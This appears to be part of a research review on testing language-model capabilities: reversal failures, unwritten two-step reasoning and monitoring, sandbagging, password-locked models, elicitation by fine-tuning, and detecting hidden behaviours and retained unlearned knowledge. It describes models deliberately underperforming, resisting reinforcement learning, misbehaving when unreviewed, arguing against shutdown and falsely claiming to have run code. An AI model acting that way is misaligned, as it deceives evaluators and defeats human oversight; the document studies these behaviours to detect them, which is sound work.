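In-context learning means using information in the prompt without changing the model's weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the data about the invented celebrities or put that whole training set in its prompt. The model answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly when the data was in its prompt and almost none after fine-tuning.

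For each description, they compared the probabilities of the right name and three wrong ones, so guessing would give 25%. The model scored near 25% before fine-tuning, as expected for people it had never encountered. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero. It gave higher probabilities to names that had followed a description in training, regardless of the question.

A bias this strong could hide a weak association with the correct name. It may also have affected the probability test by Berglund and colleagues, where the random name was slightly more probable than the correct one in 11 of the 12 runs. Some of the random names may have come from the groups in which names followed descriptions. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing wrong answers only from names that appeared in the same position in training as the correct one.

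Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tried to reduce the bias during training. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 120 invented people and also trained it to produce random names from the full list without any description. The model still failed on reversed questions, even with up to 16 attempts at each. If it had guessed evenly among the 120 names, it would have found the right one at least once in 16 attempts about 13% of the time (1 − (119/120)¹⁶), so it was probably still favouring some names over others.

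The prompt and fine-tuning tests differed in other ways. The tests with facts in the prompt used an instruction-tuned model, and for the largest datasets Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of the documents, because very long prompts made the model worse. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap between nearly all and almost none. However, they tested only one model.

#### When facts support one another

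Lampinen and colleagues also built a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, and replaced the real words with nonsense ones. After fine-tuning on these facts, the model did better than chance on reversed questions. They suggest that related facts also helped it infer the answer. For example, if a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the fact about wings may help it infer that an eagle is a bird.

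Isolated facts are therefore better for testing whether a model can reverse a fact without help from other facts. Connected facts are better for predicting how often the problem will matter in practice, because they are closer to what a model learns in ordinary training.

### Remedies for the reversal curse

The most direct remedy is to add the missing direction to the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained in the usual way with the same amount of computation. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write rephrasings of the training documents and inferences from them, including reversals, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning then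 worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt.

The added text already contains the reversed facts, so these results show that a model can store a fact in both directions, but not that it can work out one direction from the other.

Another remedy is to change what the model has to predict. Most language models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it. Masked training instead hides words anywhere in a sentence, and the model fills them in. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learned by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%.

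Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated why masking helps. They compared ordinary next-word training with two kinds of masked training. One used a model that reads the whole sentence at once. The other trained an ordinary language model to write out complete sentences from versions with gaps.

| Facts | Next-word training | Masked, reading the whole sentence | Masked, writing out the sentence | Either masked method, but never hiding A |
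|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Masked training helps because it gives the model practice in the target direction, even on the test facts, which appeared in training only in the original order. When the software hides A in "A is B", the model has to predict A from B, as the reversed question requires. The benefit disappeared when the software never hid A, as the last column shows.

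Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found no sign that a fact and its reverse share a representation. The models seemed to store them separately, although the analysis would have missed a complicated link between them. On the last two sets of facts, the two kinds of masked training used different models, one with 340 million parameters and the other with 4 billion, so their results can't be compared fairly.

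Other results from 2026 challenge the view that next-word prediction makes the failure inevitable. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the training data called an identity bridge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks, compared with almost none when trained only on the forward facts. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a new model design that overcomes the problem without masking or specially prepared data.

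*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that reversal failures persist even in models that can read text in both directions, and *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) describes the existing training remedies as specialised.

#### Answering by a different route

A model that reasons in writing can answer a reversed question without retrieving the fact in reverse. Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason before answering, and tested it on 30 people whose names it had never had to produce from a description. It did much better than it did without reasoning, but worse than when the facts were in the prompt.

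In one example, the model had to name a free-diver who had swum with the Kraken. It recalled one person after another and checked each one's description against the question, so it never had to go directly from the description to the name. This method works only if the right name comes up and the model recalls that person's description correctly.

Such a success is evidence against the claim that the model cannot answer the question, but not against the claim that it cannot retrieve the name directly. To test the second claim, an evaluator has to prevent the model from reasoning through a list.

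The tests on invented celebrities therefore support a limited claim of inability. After ordinary fine-tuning on isolated facts in one order, the GPT-3 and Llama models could not directly retrieve them in the other order, with any of the settings tried and up to 40,000 examples. The later tests on Gemini models support a similar claim. The wider claim that language models cannot reverse facts is false, since even the smallest GPT-3 model could reverse facts given in its prompt. The identity bridge's 50% success rate also refutes the claim that next-word training makes it impossible to reverse facts stored in the weights.

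### Combining two facts without written reasoning

The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. A model can write down "John Lennon" before answering, or it can answer immediately, in which case any intermediate step has to happen inside the network. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) studies the second case because a model's reasoning is easier to monitor if the model has to write it down.

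The invented facts came in linked pairs, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. The target behaviour is answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" immediately, and the matched alternative is answering it with the reasoning written out.

They created 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data included the separate facts and the combined questions, answered both with and without reasoning, so that the model could learn what a combined question requires. For the other 243, the data included only the separate facts, and the combined questions served as the test. With 30 paraphrases of each question, the training set had 68,580 examples.

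Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models learned the separate facts and could answer many new questions that combined them when allowed to write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers also checked for partial knowledge by measuring the loss on the correct answers. This loss was about the same as the loss on answers shuffled between questions, so the models were not giving the correct answer even a slightly higher probability.

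#### Two attempts to repair the failure

Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the model failed because it stored the facts in the wrong order. Information passes through a network's layers in sequence. If the layer that stores Hay's birthplace comes before the layer that stores Russ's marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were scattered at random, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone would leave accuracy at around 50%. They trained Llama to store the marriages in earlier layers than the birthplaces, and it still failed.

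They also added a training signal that rewarded the network for representing the intermediate person while processing the question. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. They note that this signal encouraged only the first step and did not train the network to use the result for the second.

These attempts make the bounded claim stronger, because they test specific reasons for the failure and do not just repeat the same training.

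### Conditions in which models combined the facts

Several changes to the test produced successes, and each rules out a different explanation or wider claim.

| Condition | Result | What the success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions about each fact | Almost all correct | The model had not learned the facts |
| Combined question with written reasoning | High accuracy | The model misunderstood the question or could not use the facts in a new one |
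| Both facts in the prompt, without written reasoning | Better than chance | The model can never combine two facts in an immediate answer |
| Both facts in the same training document | Better than chance | Fine-tuned facts can never produce an immediate answer to a combined question |
| One invented fact and one fact from the original training | About 20% correct | The model can never combine separately learned facts in an immediate answer |

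Having the facts in the prompt makes the task easier because the model can read both instead of retrieving them from its weights. Balesni and colleagues included facts about ten other couples and shuffled the order, so the model still had to find the right ones.

The success with both facts in one document is harder to interpret because the model may learn a direct association between Russ and Showing and never use Hay. When facts about three other couples separated the two sentences, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still lower than for shuffled answers. The lower loss shows that some information remained, but not whether the model combined two facts or learned a weak direct link.

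#### One invented fact and one real fact

In a more informative test from the 2025 version of the study, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about fictional people, such as a person's favourite programming language, then asked about the language's real properties, such as who created the person's favourite language. No earlier text could have linked the fictional person to the language's creator, so the model must combine the facts to score above chance.

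The experiment used 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question. The model correctly answered over 99% of the questions about the invented facts, about 65% of those about the real facts and about 20% of those that combined the two. If recall of one fact is independent of recall of the other, the model could recall both for about 64% of the combined questions (0.99 × 0.65), and it combined them correctly in roughly three out of ten of those cases (0.20 ÷ 0.64).

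This result disproves the claim that models cannot combine separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning. But it does not show why models succeed when the second fact is real and fail when it is invented. The test with a real fact also used different relations, 20 passes through the training data instead of one, a much lower learning rate and no paraphrases. Balesni and colleagues report that the training differences did not explain the result in preliminary experiments. A stricter pair would keep the relation and training the same and change only whether the second fact was invented or real.

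They suggest that the problem may be the intermediate item, Hay. In training, Hay is the answer in one fact and part of the question in the other, and the model may represent it differently in the two roles. Real items appear in many contexts in the original training, which might connect the roles, but the researchers have not tested this. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews related studies in which a network correctly identified the intermediate item but its later layers often failed to use it.

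### Real facts and newer models

Tests that use only real facts have the opposite weakness, which is that a model can answer correctly without combining any facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it gives the right answer by association. They exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

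In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) reduced such shortcuts by linking unrelated facts through numbers. For example, one question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
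| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

These models had to answer without written reasoning. For Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the question was also followed by filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave them more computation before answering. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on questions with two facts and Claude Opus 4 scored 17%. An evaluator who left it out would have substantially underestimated both models.

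The Gemini result is less certain than the others because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning. He counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning remained hidden. The scores also depend on which facts the test uses. With better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's score rose to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly to 53%.

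The same study tested a prediction the researcher Leo Gao made in January 2023, that future language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao's proposed test question was to add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Euler's age at death. Three years later, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. On a harder question, which required converting such a sum into the name of an element, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

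#### Smaller models can still fail with the facts in front of them

*Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) describes a closely matched pair of prompts for models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens. The easier version states people's birth years and asks for one of them. The harder version also says that other people were born in the same years as the first group, and asks for the birth year of one of these others. Both versions end with a person's name followed by "was born in the year of".

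Every model scored at least 99.1% on the easier version when the prompt contained no other text. Most scored close to 33.3% on the harder one, as expected from guessing among three years. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. If such a model either solves a question or guesses, a score of 50% means it solves about a quarter of the questions and guesses on the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5).

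The pair shows that the models could read the birth years and produce a year in the right format. But the harder version also requires an extra step, so the result could reflect general weakness rather than a specific inability to combine facts. Larger models can combine facts in a prompt. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of the relevant facts and repeated the question and tables, it answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly, and over 75% of the four-step ones.

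A different training method can also help. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains models on intermediate states that they do not have to write out as part of the answer. On questions that combine two facts, including facts from the fine-tuning data, this brought accuracy close to that of written reasoning. This shows that the failure depends on the procedure. The original result still stands, because the new method adds a mechanism that the earlier models did not have.

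The experiments with invented facts therefore support only the narrow claim that the four models, after one pass of fine-tuning on facts in separate documents, could not combine two of those facts in an immediate answer. Language models do not always have to write down their reasoning to combine separately learned facts. Llama 3 8B did it without written reasoning when one of the facts was real, and stronger models can now combine two or even three real facts this way. A safety argument that relied on such reasoning always being visible would therefore have failed. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing how well monitoring works by giving AI agents realistic tasks while another model reads their reasoning and tries to catch misbehaviour.

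## When the model may be withholding or suppressing the behaviour

A minimal-pair control can't show that the model tried equally hard at both behaviours. If a model sandbags (deliberately underperforms) only on the target behaviour, the result looks the same as inability, however well the evaluator has matched the training and the difficulty.

Safety evaluations are especially open to this problem because the target task is usually dangerous and the alternative harmless. If an evaluator tests whether a model can find security flaws in software, and uses finding ordinary bugs as the alternative, the tasks differ in the consequences of success as well as the kind of flaw. A developer may restrict a model that finds security flaws but not one that finds ordinary bugs, so a model that tries to avoid restrictions has a reason to fail only the target. The evaluator can add a second alternative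 that looks as dangerous as the target and that the model has completed in earlier tests. If the model completes this task again, it is not holding back on everything that looks dangerous, though it may still be holding back on the target.

Selective underperformance of this kind is technically possible. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models, training two of them to underperform under certain conditions, and another team had to find those two. One of the two underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles, so its results on science questions or programming could not show whether it was underperforming on the puzzles.

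### When fine-tuning should remove underperformance

Evaluators can try to train the model to stop underperforming. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out the assumptions behind this approach.

Some causes of underperformance need no special training. Developers often evaluate a helpful-only model, a version that they have trained to carry out any request. If a model avoids harmful tasks in general, this training will probably include some of the tasks it avoids and so remove the habit. Sandbagging on a single important task may survive, because the training may never include that task. Redwood Research therefore considers fine-tuning on the capability in question, using some tasks for training and others for the test. The argument that this works has three steps:

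1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. Underperforming on the training tasks increases the training loss or reduces the reward.
3. Training then removes the underperformance, on the test tasks as well.

The third step relies on sandbagging being an extra piece of reasoning, such as "I'm being evaluated and should do badly". If training can reduce the loss by removing that reasoning, a few examples may be enough, just as a few are enough to stop a model refusing requests. *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly argues that such training only has to change what the model is trying to do, not teach it a skill.

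The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the optimistic view in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*. The hypothesis holds that if a model can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, existing training techniques can nearly always get the model to do it. It excludes wildly superhuman models.

#### Where the argument can fail

The first step can fail when there are few tasks. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer who randomly divides ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, such as secretly cooperating with another AI, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, in which case training would never penalise the sandbagging. Training on a matched alternative has the same weakness, because the model may not be holding back on the alternative.

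The second step can fail if the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do. A model that copies them perfectly has no training loss left to reduce, even if it is performing far below its best. The model's best method may also differ from a person's. On one set of research engineering problems, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to work like the experts might make them worse.

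The third step can fail if there are too few demonstrations, or if the model sandbags so rarely that it hardly affects the average loss. A model might also interfere with its own training, though Redwood Research considers this speculative and likely to require very advanced abilities. Reinforcement learning can also fail if the model avoids trying the approach that would earn a reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) studied this using model organisms, which are models that researchers have given a known property for study. These models could resist reinforcement learning on particular tasks while performing normally on others, but fine-tuning on demonstrations quickly recovered the capability.

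#### What demonstrations can guarantee

Redwood Research's later analysis, *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, addresses some of these worries. Fine-tuning on enough good demonstrations of the tested tasks should raise the model at least to the level of the demonstrations or to the highest level it can imitate, whichever is lower. If a model still plays chess worse than a grandmaster after training on grandmasters' moves, it was probably below that level before training. If it plays as well as a grandmaster, it may have been capable of even better play, because the demonstrations only show grandmaster-level moves.

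This guarantee holds even if training doesn't remove the model's general tendency to sandbag. If training only teaches the model to stop sandbagging on chess, that is enough for a chess test. But a failure after training shows only that the model cannot imitate the demonstrated method. A model that fails to copy a human hacker's steps might still break into the computer in another way.

People using reinforcement learning can suggest approaches to the model and check that it tries them, or can add demonstrations. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tests reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on demonstrations, with weaker models as supervisors, on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Fine-tuning disrupted the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then elicited the model's full performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost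 always led the model to exploit faults in the scoring. Fine-tuning alone was nearly sufficient when the supervisor was only moderately weaker, but not when it was much weaker. The combination failed when the model could distinguish training from deployment, because the model then performed well in training and resumed sandbagging afterwards.

A model might also deliberately avoid learning something new. Redwood Research distinguishes this from hiding an existing skill, because a model that has avoided learning a skill cannot use it to do harm. In a minimal-pair control, a model's failure to learn the target may therefore correctly show that it lacks the capability now, but it does not show that the model couldn't have learned it.

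### Tests on models with known hidden capabilities

Evaluators can measure how well elicitation works only if they already know what the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the capability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with the password.

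The main experiments tested models with about 7 billion parameters on writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions. For the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information and is easier to memorise.

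With enough good demonstrations, performance came close to the level with the password on every task except explaining faults in code. On that task, the hidden skill was better than the demonstrations because Greenblatt and colleagues had developed it with reinforcement learning. When they used the stronger model's explanations as demonstrations, the gap almost disappeared. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, left performance below the level with the password, however many they used. These results support Redwood Research's point that the quality of the demonstrations limits what fine-tuning can reveal.

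Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the performance on writing code and explaining faults if the locked model already succeeded often enough. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model's initial answers were very poor, because there were few correct ones to reward.

When the researchers had locked several kinds of problem, training on one often unlocked the others, but training on a kind they had not locked was not very effective at unlocking the rest. A matched alternative that the model performs normally is like a kind that was not locked, so training on it may leave any sandbagging on the target in place.

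#### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compares more methods on password-locked models and on a new kind of model organism designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the capability of both kinds, but steering (changing a model's internal activity while it runs) did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the capability of the new kind. Combining methods seemed to help, and the study recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

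Prompting worked less well in the exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. At first the evaluators could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly and suspected all three that were not sandbagging. Different prompts improved different models, and one of the sandbagging models improved less than some of those that were not sandbagging.

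Once training was allowed, the evaluators fine-tuned the models on one correct demonstration of a task, which exposed the model that sandbagged broadly. They ran out of time to try this on the security puzzles, where the model that sandbagged selectively was underperforming. In a later test, one puzzle demonstration raised that model's score on the puzzles by about 35 percentage points, but training it on other tasks had almost no effect on that score. Training the sandbagging models to stop refusing requests did not help either.

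The same method also raised the scores of honest models. One of them gained 10 points on hard science questions after a single demonstration. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The selective model gained 35 points, but the password raised its score by only 13, so the gain from training overstated how much ability it had been hiding. The evaluators also trained for many rounds and kept the version with the largest gain on the test, which favours lucky results. Taylor and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

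In all these successes, researchers had hidden the capability on purpose and could already bring it out with a password. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that capabilities hidden in other ways may be harder to recover. On a small artificial task, models they trained to be locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. An evaluator can still use a model organism as a positive control, by checking that the planned elicitation procedure recovers a known hidden version of the target capability. If it does not, failure on the model under evaluation is weak evidence of inability.

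### Telling elicitation from teaching

A score after fine-tuning can't show whether the training elicited an existing capability or taught a new one, because in both cases the model may start at chance and improve with more data.

How much the model has to change is more informative. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) measured how many trained parameters a model needs to reach a given performance. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. That is too little to contain a detailed new skill, so the rest of the skill must come from the original model.

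Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure based on information instead of parameters. It starts from the model's loss on each training example just before the model learns from it. The excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* before training on it, *n* is the number of examples and *L* is the trained model's average loss on new examples. If the loss is in bits, EDL estimates how many bits of useful information the model took from the training data.

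Suppose three models each train on 100 questions, each with four possible answers. A model that guesses has a loss of 2 bits per question, and a model that is certain of the right answer has a loss of 0.

| What happens in training | Total loss on first seeing each question | 100 × final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers perfectly after one example | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| The loss falls evenly from 2 bits to 0 | About 100 bits | 0 | About 100 bits |
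| The answers are random, and the model keeps guessing | 200 bits | 200 bits | 0 |

The first two models have the same starting accuracy and the same final accuracy, but the first needed about a fiftieth as much information as the second, which suggests elicitation. The last row shows why a low EDL matters only if performance has improved.

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. The tests covered several model families and tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model already knew.

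If a model needs only a little information to learn a behaviour, that doesn't prove it already had the ability, because some new rules are very simple. One example might teach a model to answer "yes" to every question about blue shapes, even if it had never followed that rule before. Part of the early improvement may also come from learning the answer format, and larger models may learn faster. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that 29 examples of written reasoning greatly improved a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. The largest model may already have had the reasoning skills, or it may have needed fewer examples to learn them.

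An evaluator can use EDL to check a minimal pair. If the alternative needed 5 bits and the model still fails at the target after 5,000, the model probably already had the alternative and would have had to learn the target. The pair then shows that the training could bring out an existing behaviour, but not that it could teach a new one. A better alternative would be one the model also had to learn.

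### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply a similar idea to hidden tendencies, meaning behaviours that a model can produce but shows only in rare situations, such as claiming to have run code that it has not run. They train a small part of the model on examples that openly show the behaviour. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour with fewer trainable parameters than one that does not.

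The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect examples of the suspected behaviour. Most of the tests used 450.
2. Choose several fractions of the trainable parameters, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 100%. For larger models, these are fractions of an adapter and not of the whole model.
3. For each fraction *p*, pick that share of the parameters at random and train only those, usually for 100 steps.
4. At regular intervals, have another language model score how strongly the answers to new prompts show the behaviour.
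5. Divide the score by the score that the same model reaches when all the parameters are trainable.
6. Repeat the procedure with a control model or a control behaviour.

The fifth step gives the recovered-elicitability ratio:

*R* = (score after training a fraction *p*) / (score after training all the parameters)

If a model scores 60 with 5% of the parameters and 80 with all of them, *R* is 0.75. Dividing the first score by the second corrects for behaviours that are hard for a model to learn fully. A control model is similar in size to the tested model but is not thought to have the hidden behaviour. A control behaviour is one that the tested model is not thought to be hiding.

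The choice of fraction is critical. With too few parameters, no model learns anything, and with too many, every model learns the behaviour equally well. The fractions that worked best varied between tests:

| Model and hidden behaviour | Comparison | Fractions that separated them |
|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3-8B model organisms | A control model for each | 3–10% for most, 10–50% for laziness |
| Seven model organisms based on Qwen3-14B | The original Qwen3-14B | Most clearly at 10–20% |
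| Gemma 3 27B, apparent emotional distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | 15–25% |
| Gemma 3 27B, apparent emotional distress | Answering in Greek, mentioning birds | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, false claims of running code | Angry outbursts, recommending hard drugs | 5–10% |

#### Five models and five behaviours

The five Qwen3-8B organisms misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers. One accepted flawed reasoning, one left out obvious risks, one stopped before finishing a task, one argued against being shut down and one recommended tempting short-term choices. The controls were trained on the same instructions, but always with good answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack, each tested on 100 answers per model, revealed the hidden behaviours no more often in the organisms than in the controls. After training with 5% of the parameters trainable, every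 organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control, on average over three runs.

An auditor usually wouldn't have such a well-matched control. Kane and colleagues therefore used a crossed design, training each of the five organisms on each of the five behaviours. With 5% of the parameters, four of the five recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour but not the other behaviours. A general readiness to learn bad behaviour can't explain this, because each of the four quickly learned a different one.

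Laziness was the exception, because all five models had trouble learning it with so few parameters, including the one that already had the tendency. Kane and colleagues suspect the format is the cause, because the model has to work through a list in these examples, while the other four behaviours involve ordinary prose. An auditor relying on the crossed test at 5% would have missed this hidden behaviour. When every model fails, the evaluator should try larger fractions before drawing a conclusion.

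The seven organisms based on Qwen3-14B came from another team's collection, AuditBench. This time the training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but not the same. For a model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the examples contained dismissals of internal safety checks and arguments for rapid release. The method still separated the organisms from the original model over five runs. But Kane and colleagues had selected organisms that showed their hidden behaviour clearly, so the result may not hold for subtler ones.

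#### Gemma and Qwen

Nobody had deliberately hidden anything in the Gemma and Qwen models. Earlier work had found that Gemma expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. With 15–25% of the adapter's parameters, Gemma reached about the same level of distress as with all of them, while the Qwen and OLMo control models did not. Because these models differ from Gemma in many other ways, comparing behaviours within Gemma is a useful check. In that comparison, 5% was enough for distress, but Gemma needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or fill its answers with birds. The fraction needed for distress differed between the two tests, so an evaluator should not apply one test's threshold to another.

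Another team had run a large automated search for prompts that cause odd behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The search found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. Limited-parameter fine-tuning gave the same ranking. At 5%, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The three behaviours may also differ in difficulty. A false claim about code fits easily into an otherwise normal answer, while an angry outburst requires a different tone, and safety training has probably discouraged drug recommendations more strongly. Testing a model known not to make false claims about code would help to separate these explanations.

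#### Why a low ratio does not show inability

Limited-parameter fine-tuning detects tendencies, so a low ratio does not mean that the model cannot produce the behaviour. Gemma had a low ratio for answering in Greek when 5% of its parameters were trained, but it learned to do so when more were trained. If a model never shows the behaviour even after all its parameters are trained, both scores are zero and the ratio is undefined. To test for inability, an evaluator has to look at the score with all the parameters trainable, together with the training checks in the earlier sections.

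A high ratio can still be evidence against inability, because it suggests the model already had much of what the behaviour requires. But the method has not been tested on hidden skills such as difficult programming, where a model might need to learn more than a style of answering.

Kane and colleagues list several other limits. They did not compare the method with other auditing methods in a realistic setting, or measure how often it gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. An auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour and have examples of it, and it is unclear how similar those examples must be to the real behaviour. They also tried only a few behaviours on each model. The method does not identify the situation that triggers the behaviour, so an auditor who gets a positive result still has to find it.

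### Relearning speed

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model through further training, called unlearning. They can also filter the relevant material out of the training data. A model produced by either method may fail the same test, but the unlearned model may still contain the knowledge in a suppressed form. Kane and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that unlearning methods left the capabilities in place and that a few steps of fine-tuning brought the unwanted behaviour back.

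Relearning speed can help distinguish suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. The evaluator uses the same examples to fine-tune the unlearned model and a model never trained on the material, then compares their learning curves. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study models trained on filtered data, and found that these models withstood much more fine-tuning on the missing material than models with safeguards added after training.

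The comparison needs its own matched control, because one model may learn faster than the other. Suppose the unlearned model needs 50 examples to reach 80% on the removed material, and the filtered model needs 2,000. If both need about 2,000 examples for equally difficult material that neither has seen, the unlearned model's advantage is specific to the removed material, which suggests that it kept some of the knowledge. If the unlearned model is also 40 times faster on the unseen material, the difference is better evidence of faster learning in general than of retained knowledge.

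Slow relearning is weaker evidence. Some hidden capabilities take longer to recover than others, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with the models they locked from the beginning. Fast relearning can also mislead, because a model that never saw the dangerous material may know enough about related subjects to learn it quickly. The evaluator can reduce this problem by fine-tuning on half of the removed facts and testing the other half, choosing facts that can't be worked out from one another. If the unlearned model recovers facts from the tested half and the filtered model does not, the unlearned model must have retained them.

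## Calculating how strongly the contrast supports inability

The checks on training, difficulty and sandbagging all help an evaluator estimate the detection rate, *q*, the probability that the procedure would have shown the capability if the model had it. With that estimate, the evaluator can use a short formula to calculate the probability that a model that failed lacks the capability.

### From a failure to odds

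The odds of inability are the probability that the model lacks the capability divided by the probability that it has it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, a test result multiplies these odds by the probability of that result for an incapable model, divided by its probability for a capable one. If an incapable model always fails, the first probability is 1. A capable model fails with probability 1 − *q*. Therefore:

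Odds of inability after a failure = odds before it × 1/(1 − *q*)

In this invented example, an evaluator starts with even odds. If the procedure would reveal the capability in only 30% of capable models, a failure multiplies the odds by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and the probability of inability rises from 50% to 59%. If the procedure would reveal it in 90% of them, the failure multiplies the odds by 10, and the probability rises to 91%. The starting odds matter too:

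| Probability of inability before the test | After a failure, *q* = 0.3 | After a failure, *q* = 0.6 | After a failure, *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 38% | 71% |
| 50% | 59% | 71% | 91% |
| 80% | 85% | 91% | 98% |

An incapable model may pass by guessing or because the grader makes a mistake. If this happens with probability *f*, a failure multiplies the odds by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*) instead. With *q* at 0.9, raising *f* from 0 to 0.5 lowers this factor from 10 to 5. Setting the pass mark well above the score expected from guessing keeps *f* small.

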